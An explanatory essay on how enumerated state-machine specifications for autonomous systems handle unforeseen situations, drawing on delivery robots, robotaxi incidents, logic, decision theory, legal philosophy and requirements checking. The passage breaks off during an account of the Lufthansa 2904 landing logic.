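# How specifications of autonomous behavior handle situations their authors never named

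## What an enumerated specification is and how a surprise gets past it

An autonomous system is a machine that acts for long stretches without a person steering it, such as a driverless taxi, a drone or a delivery robot. Its builders have to decide beforehand how it will behave, and one common way is to list the situations the machine can be in, the things that can happen to it, and what it does in each case. This list is called an *enumerated specification*. Its advantages are that a person can read it line by line and a program can check it for gaps. But the machine will also meet events that nobody put on the list, and it will still do something, even if it only carries on as before.

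In robotics the list often takes the form of a *state machine*. A *state* is a condition that the system stays in until something changes it. An *event* is a type of occurrence that the system can register, and the *response* is whatever the system does about it, whether or not its state changes. A *transition* is a rule that moves the system from one state to another when an event occurs. Some transitions have a *guard*, a condition that must also hold. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes an inspection robot that explores an area ten times. The event "success" ends the exploration only if a counter has reached zero; otherwise the system lowers the counter and the robot explores again.

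The running example is a small sidewalk delivery robot. It has three states and five events, so its table has 15 cells. Arrows mark a change of state, and the conditions after "if" are guards.

| State | Path clear | Obstacle ahead | Recipient arrives | Battery low | Operator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | If it has a trip to make, drive off → traveling; otherwise stay put | Stay put | If the code matches, unlock the lid → handing over; otherwise keep it locked | Stay put and charge | Carry out the command |
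| Traveling | Drive on | If there is room, steer around; otherwise stop and request the operator → waiting | If the code matches, stop and unlock the lid → handing over; otherwise drive on | If the charge covers the trip, drive on; otherwise turn back to the station | Stop → waiting |
| Handing over | If the compartment is empty and the lid shut, drive off → traveling; otherwise hold still | Hold still | Keep the lid open | Finish the handover | Hold still and keep the line open |

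No cell is empty, so the list is *internally complete*. It is *externally complete* only if its five events cover everything relevant that can happen to a robot on a sidewalk.

The five column headings are the robot's entire *event vocabulary*, so the table cannot express any other event. State-machine languages do have some ways to handle events that no specific rule covers. In SCXML, a standard from the web consortium W3C (2015), the machine looks for a matching transition in its current state, then in any larger state that contains it, and discards the event if it finds none. A designer can also write a *catch-all case*, a transition for "*" that matches any event no earlier rule has matched. But an occurrence never reaches the catch-all unless a sensor routine turns it into an event. Behavior trees, the main alternative in robotics, have the same problem because they also describe missions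 fixed in advance. Ghzouli and colleagues note that engineers can translate either form into the other.

### What the table takes for granted

The "path clear" column rests on an inference. Nothing happens on a sidewalk to mark the path as clear, so the robot's software raises the event when it looks for obstacles and finds none. *On Closed World Data Bases*, by the logician Raymond Reiter (1977), named the principle behind this step the *closed-world assumption*. It treats a fact as false if a database neither contains nor implies it. In Reiter's example, someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that it does not connect them.

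The closed-world assumption saves a great deal of writing. Reiter gives an example with four teachers and three students, or twelve possible pairs, and a database that records only the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. Under the assumption, the query "Who does not teach student B?" returns the two teachers with no entry for B. Under ordinary logic it returns nobody, because the eight unrecorded pairs are undecided, and someone would have to enter all eight as explicit negatives to get the same answer. Reiter states that the shortcut presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline can meet that condition because it draws up its own timetable, but nobody has a comparable record of a sidewalk.

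Reiter also found that the rule fails when knowledge is partial. Suppose a database contains only the statement "P is true of a or of b". Neither alternative can be proved, so under the rule both are false, which contradicts the database. A robot would have the same problem if its sensors reported that a dark line on the pavement was either a hose or a shadow. He proved that the contradiction cannot arise if no statement offers more than one positive alternative. A designer can meet that condition by making the sensor software output a single label, but then the uncertainty is not recorded.

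Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown. *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (Zeng and Davis, 2022) presents a program that reasons this way about containers. If an object was left in an open box, a closed-world reasoner concludes that it is still there, since no recorded event removed it. The open-world program does not draw that conclusion, because someone may have taken the object out since. But if the box had a lid on and nobody opened it, the program concludes that the object is inside, whatever else happened and wherever the box has gone. To show that a condition persists, it is enough to rule out the events that would end it.

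This kind of reasoning is useful for a machine that strangers can pick up. If somebody carries off the delivery robot with its lid locked, we can conclude without any account of the theft that the parcel is still inside as long as the lid stays shut. The drawback is that little else follows. A robot that reasoned this way about the pavement would need positive evidence that each stretch was free before it rolled forward, so it would spend much of the day standing still.

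Even positive evidence would not settle whether driving on will succeed. The wheels have to grip, the paving has to bear the robot's weight, nobody can be holding the robot by its flag, and so on. John McCarthy's *Circumscription* calls this the *qualification problem*. Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. McCarthy illustrates this with the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. A listener proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies that it doesn't rule one out either. When shown the proper solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

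McCarthy's remedy is to assume that the only things preventing an action are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. One common way to write this, which Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024), in *Know your exceptions*, set out, uses a predicate Ab for "abnormal":

∀x ((P(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x)) → Q(x))

For the robot, P(x) could mean that x is a command to drive along a clear path, and Q(x) that the robot moves forward. The reasoner keeps the set of abnormal cases as small as the facts allow. It therefore concludes that the robot will move, and withdraws that conclusion if it is given the fact that a wheel is off.

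Sacco and colleagues describe a dilemma that suggests this only renames the problem. A rule that lists its exceptions is probably false, because one forgotten exception refutes it. A rule that ends "unless something interferes" risks being true whatever happens, which would make it uninformative. McCarthy saw the second danger but answered that the open-ended rule is still useful because it prompts the reasoner to plan on using the boat. He also noted that in a puzzle, convention guarantees that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text mentions or implies, while someone standing on a real riverbank can only conjecture this. He did not think probabilities would remove the need for that conjecture, because people normally settle on the interpretation without bridges or monsters before they have defined a set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. A delivery robot is in the same position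 as the person on the riverbank, but its table is written as if nothing relevant could have been left out.

### Four kinds of surprise

Suppose someone lifts the robot off the ground. This is an *event with no name* because none of the five columns fits it, so the robot's response depends on accidents of the design. The camera, now a meter up, may detect no obstacle, in which case the software raises "path clear" and the wheels turn in the air. In principle, the robot could detect the problem from its sensor readings. Its accelerometer registers an upward jolt and its motors suddenly meet no resistance, a pattern unlike any ordinary trip. Out-of-distribution detection, which measures how unfamiliar the readings are, could flag this pattern without a named event for lifting, and a default response could then stop the wheels.

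Other surprises involve only listed events, but in a combination that nobody considered. Suppose a stack of crates blocks the sidewalk. The traveling robot finds no room to pass, stops, requests the operator and goes into the waiting state, as the table requires. Then its battery runs low. The cell for a waiting robot with a low battery reads "stay put and charge", which is sensible at the station, where its author presumably pictured the robot. There is no charger by the crates, so the robot stays there until its battery runs out. Each response was reasonable for the case its author had in mind. Nine pairs of events can coincide (a path cannot be both clear and blocked), so the three states would need 27 more cells for pairs alone, without accounting for the order in which events arrive.

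Robotaxis provide full-scale examples. A power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out both traffic signals and cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A broken traffic light should be routine for a self-driving car, but it is less so when the same outage can cut the car off from the people who help it with situations it can't resolve. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo robotaxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic in the same city over the Fourth of July in 2026, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Low batteries, heavy traffic and fireworks are all foreseeable on that date.

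A system can in principle detect an untested combination of conditions, because it has a name for each condition. It can compare the current conditions with the combinations its builders tested, but this requires a record of those tests, which the table doesn't contain.

*A listed event at an unforeseen scale* looks normal to each machine. If each of 100 delivery robots requests the operator for three minutes once in a ten-hour day, one operator is busy for 300 minutes, or half the shift. If a street fair blocks all 100 at the same moment, the last robot waits 297 minutes, nearly five hours, even though every robot has followed its table.

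The San Francisco outage worked much like this. Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though a car would occasionally request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this did not look like a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended service earlier. That seems right about the individual car, but the specification also seems partly at fault, because a car that responds by asking for help depends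 on someone being free to give it.

The machines can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, noted in a commentary on the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator's system treats every vehicle as independent. A smaller jam occurred in Chicago, where several Coco delivery robots rerouted simultaneously on leaving their station and clustered on the sidewalk, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). No single robot can detect a surprise of scale from its own events, but a program that counts requests across the fleet can do so easily if someone has installed one and chosen a threshold.

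The remaining case is the *event filed under the wrong name*. A pressurized fire hose lies across the sidewalk, and the software classifies the scene as "path clear". Unlike in the lifted robot case, the specification has a correct cell for this event, "obstacle ahead", with an adequate response, but the software selects the "path clear" cell and the robot drives on.

Self-driving cars have done something similar with fire hoses. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2022 a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's rival in San Francisco, ran over a hose in use at a fire. In February 2023 a Waymo car crept toward a hose that firefighters had just filled. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described police footage in which an officer sets a burning flare in front of the car and it keeps coming. The footage doesn't show how the software interpreted the hose. It may have had no category for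 hoses, or it may have detected an object and classified it as safe to cross.

A much more serious case is better documented. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, its cars would in many cases pull over out of traffic after a collision and in others stay where they were, depending on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact fell and how severe it seemed. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who ended up on the ground in the path of a Cruise car. The filing, as quoted by Fortune (2023), states that the system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". The car tried to pull over and dragged the person along, although staying in place was one of its available responses.

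Misfiling is the hardest of the four to catch because it leaves no trace in the table. If the sensor software reports a fire hose as "path clear" while the machine is traveling, the table already has a response for that event. The catch-all case never applies, since it covers only events that no other rule matches. Adding a column for fire hoses helps only if the software raises the new event, which is the step that failed. A measure of unfamiliarity may help if the hose produces unusual sensor readings, but not if the readings resemble those from a crack in the paving. The correction has to come from a source that does not share the mistake, such as a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. The bump when the wheel meets the hose can also provide it, but only after contact.

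Even physical contact may not alert a car to a problem. In March 2023, two Cruise cars drove through warning tape into fallen transit wires. According to a firefighter's report that Mission Local obtained, one car did not register hitting the heavy wire or dragging it on its roof for half a block. At a fire on Hayes Street that January, a Cruise car stopped only after a firefighter shouted at it, banged on its hood and finally smashed its window.

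## Can the list of situations ever be finished?

An engineer who read about these incidents could add columns to the robot's table for lifting, fire hoses and fallen wires. But it is doubtful that anyone could ever add the last column. Philosophers and decision theorists have given several reasons for this doubt, which together make an argument with three premises:

1. The world keeps producing kinds of things that the authors of a list have not considered.
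2. Even familiar things combine in more ways than anyone can review.
3. Nobody can fix the boundaries of a category in advance for every case.

The conclusion is that no finite event vocabulary lets its authors choose in advance the right response to everything relevant. Any one of the three premises would support it alone, so a defender of enumeration has to answer them all.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a world where the argument would fail in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. That world has a finite number of features, and people know all of them and every way they can combine. Lawmakers there could write a rule for each possible case, and applying the rules would never require a further choice. Hart wrote that our world isn't like that because we are "men, not gods".

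### New kinds of thing

Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Its authors are thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and have decided that quiet matters more than letting those in. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The authors didn't foresee this, so they neither specified whether the rule covers toy cars nor decided whether the child's fun is worth a little noise.

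The delivery robot's builders would face the same problem if a customer sent a household robot to collect a parcel. According to the table, the lid unlocks if the code matches. But the builders may never have considered whether to hand parcels to machines, and they might first want to look into, for example, who pays if the machine drops one.

Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, write that nobody can fully define a self-driving car's operating conditions at design time, so developers have to make assumptions and should write them down. In one of their examples, a pedestrian wants to cross the road outside the marked crossing. It can be reasonable to assume that an adult will let the car pass, but a child might step out, thinking they have the right of way.

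The premise seems true, but a robot that runs for ten years meets a finite number of things, so some finite list would cover them all. Nobody can write that list in advance. Many new things also fit an old response. For example, a rule for an "obstacle ahead" already covered the first electric scooter that someone left lying on a sidewalk.

Hart explains when a plain rule can cover this kind of variety. People kill each other in very different circumstances, yet the law can simply forbid killing, because few circumstances change how we regard it and the exceptions, such as self-defense, are easy to describe. "A person is touching the wheels" may be a similar case for the robot. The argument therefore holds only if new things keep appearing for which the listed responses are *wrong*. The household robot example suggests that there are some, but finding out how many requires the statistics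 of unseen cases.

### Combinations

Each yes-or-no feature used to describe a scene, such as whether it is raining or whether the robot is on a slope, doubles the number of possible combinations. Thirty features can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. An engineer who checked one combination per second without a break would need 34 years to check them all. With 40 features, it would take nearly 35,000 years.

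Engineers avoid this by writing rules that ignore most of the features. "If someone is touching the wheels, stop" depends on only one of the 30, so it settles half of the combinations at once. This works as long as the other 29 features make no difference. It failed for the robot stranded by the crates because the robot's rule for low battery ignored whether a charger was nearby.

Leonard Savage, a statistician who published an influential theory of rational choice in 1954, called a problem simplified in this way a *small world*. The *grand world* includes everything the decision-maker might care about. In Savage's theory, the decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and the consequence of each act in each state, which is close to what the robot's table does. A small world groups many situations together. The table's single heading "Path clear" covers situations that differ in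 the grand world, such as icy and dry paths, or school days and holidays.

Binmore (2017) stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world, because a small world is the only kind in which people can work out in advance how they would respond to everything they might learn. Savage had no general rule for deciding which distinctions are safe to drop, and considered it a matter of judgment and experience. Binmore adds that people in a large world will presumably think hardest about the events they consider likely, and would be foolish not to think again when something they had barely considered happens. A robot that runs on a fixed table can't reconsider its responses when such an event occurs.

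### Categories without fixed edges

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea behind the third premise in 1945 and called it *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019) that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. Waismann imagines checking that there is a cat next door by looking at it, patting it and getting it to purr. If it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, nothing in the way people have used the word "cat" would determine whether it was an extraordinary cat or a new species.

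Stricter definitions can remove vagueness, which is a different problem from open texture. People who disagree about who is tall can agree to draw the line at 1.835 meters, to use Shapiro and Roberts's example. The robot's builders could likewise define an obstacle as anything solid more than five centimeters high. Open texture is harder to remove because nobody knows where the next doubt will come from. The word "mother" caused little trouble until medicine allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child. Speakers can then coin terms such as "gestational mother", but doing this in advance for every possible case would be hard and not very useful.

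Some philosophers think that scientific terms are exempt from open texture because nature sets their boundaries. On this view, gold is whatever has the right atomic number, even in cases nobody has imagined. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they find it intuitively plausible that words for artifacts, such as "car" and "table", have open texture. A delivery robot mostly deals with artifacts and people, so the exemption would not help it much.

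A better objection for machines is that the robot's software labels every sensor reading, so it leaves no case undecided. Hart discusses lawmakers who do something similar when they freeze the meaning of a term. They gain predictability, but they settle future cases "in the dark", without knowing what those cases will involve. Similarly, the robot's software always produces a label, but its builders might not endorse it.

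According to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Waismann did not distinguish well enough between problems about what we can know and problems about what our words mean. If the software classifies a fire hose as "path clear", there is a right answer, and a better sensor might find it. If a household robot turns up with the code, even perfect sensors could not establish whether the robot counts as the recipient, because nobody has decided. The third premise is true, but only problems about meaning support it.

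Hart thought that a rule had a core of clear cases and that doubt was confined to its edges, which he called the *penumbra*. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller disagreed. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller asked about patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it isn't clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without considering its purpose.

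The robot's table contains a case like Fuller's. Suppose the recipient meets the robot halfway across a street and enters the right code. The table requires the robot to stop, unlock the lid, and hold still until the compartment is empty and the lid is shut. Every term applies clearly, so a reviewer who looked only for ambiguous wording would not notice that these instructions leave the robot standing in traffic.

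### Why a list cannot record its own gaps

Perhaps a specification could at least represent that something is missing from it. Economists study a similar problem, because people sign contracts without foreseeing everything that might matter. They usually use a *state-space model*. Here, unlike in the robot's table, a state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such models cannot represent an agent who is unaware of some things and knows others.

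Being unaware of something is more than not knowing it. Suppose that someone is having a house built and has never considered that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. This person doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that the person *knows* that they don't know. The proof rests on three axioms about unawareness:

- *Plausibility*: If you are unaware of an event, you don't know that it has occurred, and you don't know that you don't know.
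- *KU introspection*: You never know that you are unaware of a particular event, although you may know that there is something you have missed.
- *AU introspection*: If you are unaware of an event, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

The usual model also assumes *necessitation*, which means that agents know whatever is true in every state. Now suppose that the homeowner is unaware of the regulation. By AU introspection, the homeowner is unaware of this unawareness. By plausibility, it follows that the homeowner doesn't know the following fact: "I do not know that I am unaware of the regulation." But KU introspection makes that fact true in every state, so by necessitation the homeowner does know it. This is a contradiction, so the homeowner cannot have been unaware of the regulation, or of anything else. In symbols, with U for "unaware of", K for "knows", ¬ for "not" and Ω for the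 set of all states:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Necessitation seems too demanding for someone with a limited view of the world, so one could drop it. Dekel and colleagues replaced it with the much weaker assumption that people who are aware of an event know obvious truths about it, such as "if it happens, it happens". Under that assumption, an agent who is unaware of even one event is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

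Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's. An engineer can say that the delivery robot is unaware of being lifted because she has a word for lifting and the robot's table does not. She can't do the same for what she has missed herself. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding *subjective states*, in which some statements are neither true nor false, and give an example that satisfies versions of all three axioms.

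Two papers dispute this result. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an agent with real gaps in awareness violates necessitation, so critics cannot assume necessitation when arguing against the standard model. HeKproposes a revised version that allows for unawareness. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem does not establish its conclusion. They distinguish three notions of awareness and see no reason why standard models could not represent two of them.

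If the critics are right, an analyst can describe someone else's blind spots with simpler tools than Dekel and colleagues thought. But an engineer still wouldn't know which events are missing from her own table. The original theorem doesn't show that any particular table is incomplete either, because it concerns what a model can represent. The case for incompleteness therefore still depends on the three premises.

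### Adding "anything else"

A defender of enumeration can answer all three premises by adding a catch-all column, "anything else". Either one of the five listed events occurs or none does, so the list logically covers everything, including things that don't exist yet.

Many philosophers consider such catch-all propositions defective, but de Canson defends them in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that becoming aware of something new means becoming able to draw finer distinctions. On this view, lifting the robot was always part of "anything else", and an engineer who names it is dividing an existing column.

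This seems logically right, but the engineer also has to fill in the new column. To choose a response, she needs some idea of what will fall under its heading and how often.

She can't get the probability of "anything else" by subtraction, because the software files everything it registers under one of the five names. Suppose that the robot's log contains 10,000 events, of which 8,000 are "path clear", 1,500 are "obstacle ahead" and 500 belong to the other three types. The five types account for 100% of the log, leaving nothing for "anything else", and they would do so on any sidewalk.

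Choosing the action is just as difficult. If someone has picked the robot up, it should stop its wheels. If it is crossing tram tracks and hears an unfamiliar warning bell, stopping could be the worst thing to do. Suppose driving on does 20 units of harm in cases of the first kind, stopping does 100 in cases of the second, and the right action does none. If q is the share of cases of the second kind, stopping does less harm on average when 100q < 20(1 − q), that is, when q is below one in six. We can't learn q or the amounts of harm from the label "anything else". We can estimate the harm only by imagining particular cases, and we could have named any case we can imagine.

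Some decision theorists have nevertheless shown how to reason about a category like this. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add an outcome called "none of the above" to the known consequences of a person's actions. Suppose the robot has two actions, driving on and stopping, and two known outcomes, an on-time delivery and a late one. With the extra outcome, each action has three possible results, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of results, or states, only four of which can be fully described. If a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if the incompletely described states had probabilities and the unknown outcome had a utility. A low utility expresses fear of the unknown, and a high one expresses excitement.

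"Anything else" can therefore have a probability in this model, but that probability comes from the person's own choices. Two engineers with the same table and the same logs could assign it very different probabilities and both satisfy the axioms.

An earlier proposal has the same limitation. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) describes how beliefs might change when someone discovers a new possibility. The old possibilities keep their relative likelihoods. If the robot's designers had considered only clear and blocked paths, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and then gave lifting a probability of 10%, the other two would fall to 72% and 18%. The rule determines those two figures, but the designers must choose the 10% without its help. Discovering a new possibility also doesn't always reduce the number that remain. Karni and Vierø note that each newly explored region of the Earth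 left less to explore, while the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA made people feel more ignorant.

Experience may be a better guide. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) begins from the puzzle that any particular growth in awareness takes us by surprise, yet we seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise us. An operator could reasonably expect more surprises in a robot's first week in a new city than in its third year on the same route, and could send someone to walk alongside it for that first week. The operator's track record thus gives the catch-all case some content that the words "anything else" do not provide.

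### Domains that people can close

In some settings, the list can be complete. Binmore writes that a game counts as a small world almost by definition. The rules of chess determine what a move is, so if a player's sleeve knocks over a knight, the players put it back rather than treat it as a new kind of move. New kinds of things and unclear boundaries therefore cause no trouble, but the number of combinations still does. Savage thought that nobody could play chess by working out a complete plan beforehand. A program can have a response to every legal position without anyone having reviewed them all.

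Communication protocols are closed for a similar reason. A protocol specifies the format of every valid message, and in many protocols the receiver discards anything else. If the sender gets no acknowledgment, it sends the message again. This catch-all response works well because discarding a garbled message does little harm, whatever garbled it. Only the set of formats is closed, though, since a valid message can still contain false information.

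An industrial robot arm in a fenced cell handles only the parts that come in on a conveyor. If someone opens the gate, a switch cuts the power to the arm. The switch works the same way for a technician, a lost visitor or a dog, so nobody has to list who might come in. This works only because the arm can safely stop at almost any moment, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* compares a manufacturer that can prove which design for a can uses the least tin with one that designs a flight control system, where operating conditions are too complex and uncertain for that kind of proof.

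People can close other domains by changing the environment. An elevator, for example, runs in its own shaft behind doors that stay shut until the car arrives. The law sometimes does this by convention. Hart points out that it doesn't matter which side of the road a country drives on, as long as everyone can easily tell which it is.

A company could do much the same for its delivery robots by building a fenced lane across a business park, with a locker at each end. Pedestrians could no longer pick up a robot on its way, and firefighters would have little reason to lay a hose across the lane. The company would have to maintain the fence and keep the gates shut, because the table would be complete only while they kept other things out. The robots would also no longer be able to deliver to front doors.

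## What a static completeness check proves

A static completeness check searches a specification, without running the machine, for situations that have no response. A program or a patient reader can do this because it only requires comparing the responses with the states and events that the document names. The check can establish internal completeness, but external completeness is a relation between the document and the world. Checking that in the same way would require a list of everything relevant that the world can produce, and if the authors had such a list, they would have used it to write the specification.

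Internal completeness is still worth having. Leveson (2000) writes in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* that accidents and major losses involving computers usually result from incomplete or otherwise flawed requirements rather than coding errors. A program that faithfully implements a specification with a missing case can pass every test engineers derive from that specification.

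Checkers find errors in real projects. *Model Checking Complete Requirements Specifications Using Abstraction* (Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer, 1999) describes tools for SCR, a notation that sets out software requirements in tables. NASA researchers used the SCR checker on requirements for International Space Station software and found several errors. Engineers at the avionics company Rockwell-Collins used the checker with an editor and a simulator, and found 24 errors, many of them serious, in the requirements for an example flight guidance system.

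### Checking one row by hand

Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, defined a set of criteria for finding errors in the requirements of software that controls physical processes. There were 26 at first and about 60 by 2000. Some concern startup and shutdown, because most accidents, according to Leveson, happen then or while a system is changing from one mode to another. Three of them define *robustness*, the ability to respond to whatever input arrives:

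1. Every state has a transition for every possible input.
2. In every state, the conditions on the outgoing transitions, joined by "or", form a *tautology*, a statement that is true whatever the facts are.
3. Every state has a transition for the case where no input arrives for a given time (a *timeout*).

In the check for the delivery robot's "traveling" row, R stands for "there is room to pass", M for "the code matches" and C for "the charge covers the trip".

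| Event | Conditions in the cell | Joined by "or" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path clear | None | Always true | Pass |
| Obstacle ahead | Room; otherwise | R ∨ ¬R | Pass |
| Recipient arrives | Code matches; otherwise | M ∨ ¬M | Pass |
| Battery low | Charge covers the trip; otherwise | C ∨ ¬C | Pass |
| Operator calls | None | Always true | Pass |
| No event for half a second | No cell | – | Fail |

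The word "otherwise" makes the middle three cells pass automatically. If the table instead told the robot to drive on when the charge is above 20% and turn back when it is below 15%, a robot at 17% would have no instruction. A program will catch this gap, which a person could easily miss in a long table.

Every cell in the robot's table has an entry, but no column covers the case where events stop arriving. If the camera software crashes while the robot is traveling, it sends no more events, and the robot keeps following its last instruction, which was to drive on. Adding a sixth column that stops the robot after half a second without any event would fix this. At a walking pace of 1.4 meters per second, the robot would roll about 70 centimeters before the timeout applied.

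Unlike the other columns, a timeout can respond to a frozen camera, a loose cable or a software bug even if nobody listed those causes, because each of them stops events from arriving. It doesn't help when the cause produces a wrong event instead, as when someone lifts the robot and the camera keeps reporting a clear path.

The row passes once the sixth column is filled in, but the check does not test whether any of the responses is good. The cell "stay put and charge" also passes, although it strands a waiting robot beside a stack of crates.

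A complete rule can also mishandle a missing measurement. R ∨ ¬R is a tautology, but the software evaluates a stand-in for R, such as "the distance to the nearest obstacle is less than one meter". In standard floating-point arithmetic, an invalid reading takes the value "not a number", and any less-than comparison with that value is false. A rule that says "stop if the distance is less than one meter; otherwise drive on" will therefore make a robot with a broken distance sensor drive on. The rule is complete because its "otherwise" covers both a clear path and a missing measurement.

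Leveson notes that the robustness criteria ensure that some transition is always available, but don't guarantee that the specification includes every assumption about the environment, or that "there is a defined response for all possible input conditions the environment can produce". She considers absolute completeness probably unattainable for most specifications, since the only complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. She asks instead for *sufficient* completeness, which means that the specification separates acceptable from unacceptable software in the respects that its designers and customers care about. Sufficiency depends on the system's purpose, so a program can't determine it from the table alone.

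A checker can only cover inputs that someone has declared possible. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer use a simplified safety system that injects coolant into a nuclear reactor when the water pressure is too low. Pressure in their model is a whole number from 0 to 2,000, and in one version it can change by at most 10 units from one state to the next. If a pipe burst and the pressure fell by 50 units between two readings, that version would not cover the event. The people who built the model also assumed that only one monitored quantity changes at a time. If the same assumption were applied to the delivery robot, a path couldn't become blocked at the moment the battery ran low, and the 27 cells for pairs of simultaneous events would be unnecessary. The assumption makes the check feasible, and it may be a good approximation for a fast computer that handles inputs one by one.

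A rule can cover every case and still depend on an assumption about the physical layout. *A Requirements Modeling Language for the Component Behavior of Cyber Physical Robotics* (Ringert, Rumpe and Wortmann, 2014) describes robots that follow lines on a floor to deliver coffee. When two of them meet head-on, a robot carrying fresh coffee stops and waits, and one without coffee moves aside. "Carrying coffee or not" is a tautology, so the rule covers every case. Two robots that both carried fresh coffee would each wait for the other, but the designers judged that this can't happen because the delivery points branch out from the coffee machine like a tree. A new shortcut between two branches could make it possible without any change to the specification.

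### An aircraft that is neither airborne nor on the ground

The best-known test of an automatic checker involved TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Leveson and her colleagues had written its requirements as a large state machine. Mats Heimdahl and Leveson then built a tool to analyze those requirements and described it in *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements* (1996).

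The direct way to check a state machine is to generate and examine every configuration it can reach. This soon becomes impractical, since a system of 20 components with four states each has 4²⁰ configurations, or about 1.1 trillion. Heimdahl and Leveson's tool instead examined the transitions out of each state, much as in the hand check above. For the same system, that means examining 80 states. They also had rules for combining the parts, so that properties they had verified for small pieces carried over to the whole specification.

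For each state, the tool checked whether the conditions covered every case and whether two of them could be true at once. The conditions often missed some cases. The tool also found a hazardous conflict between two *sensitivity levels*, settings that determine how early TCAS II warns the pilots. The same circumstances satisfied the conditions for both levels, so two teams could each have followed the requirements and built systems that gave different amounts of warning.

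The shortcut produced spurious reports. A tool that examines only the conditions on transitions can't determine which combinations are possible. If one condition is "altitude above 10,000 feet" and another is "altitude below 5,000 feet", and the tool treats them as unrelated, it may report a problem for an aircraft that meets both conditions. Somebody has to find and discard such reports, or give the tool facts that rule them out.

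One of those facts was that an aircraft is either Airborne or On-Ground. Without it, the tool reported cases in which an aircraft was neither. Heimdahl and Leveson treated those reports as errors and removed them.

They were right within the model, because the state machine has two states for this purpose and is always in exactly one of them. But the fact they supplied differs from the tautologies in the delivery robot's row. "Airborne or not airborne" is true by logic, while "airborne or on the ground" is true only if there is nothing in between. That holds for the software's states, but it may not hold for a physical aircraft, which can have one wheel on the runway. The discarded reports happened to include a reasonable question about how the software should classify an aircraft partway through landing.

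The question may hardly matter for collision avoidance, since an aircraft usually settles onto its wheels within moments. But it mattered a great deal for the braking system of the Airbus A320 flying as Lufthansa flight 2904. That system was unrelated to TCAS II but made a similar distinction. The flight, carrying 70 people, landed in Warsaw on September 14, 1993, in heavy rain and a changing wind. This account follows the official accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996).

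An A320 slows down with its wheel brakes and two other devices. *Ground spoilers* are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the aircraft onto its wheels. *Thrust reversers* redirect the engines' thrust forward. Either would be dangerous if it deployed fully at the wrong moment in flight, so the aircraft's logic kept them locked until it detected a landing. After the pilots had selected them, the conditions were these:

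- The spoilers extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

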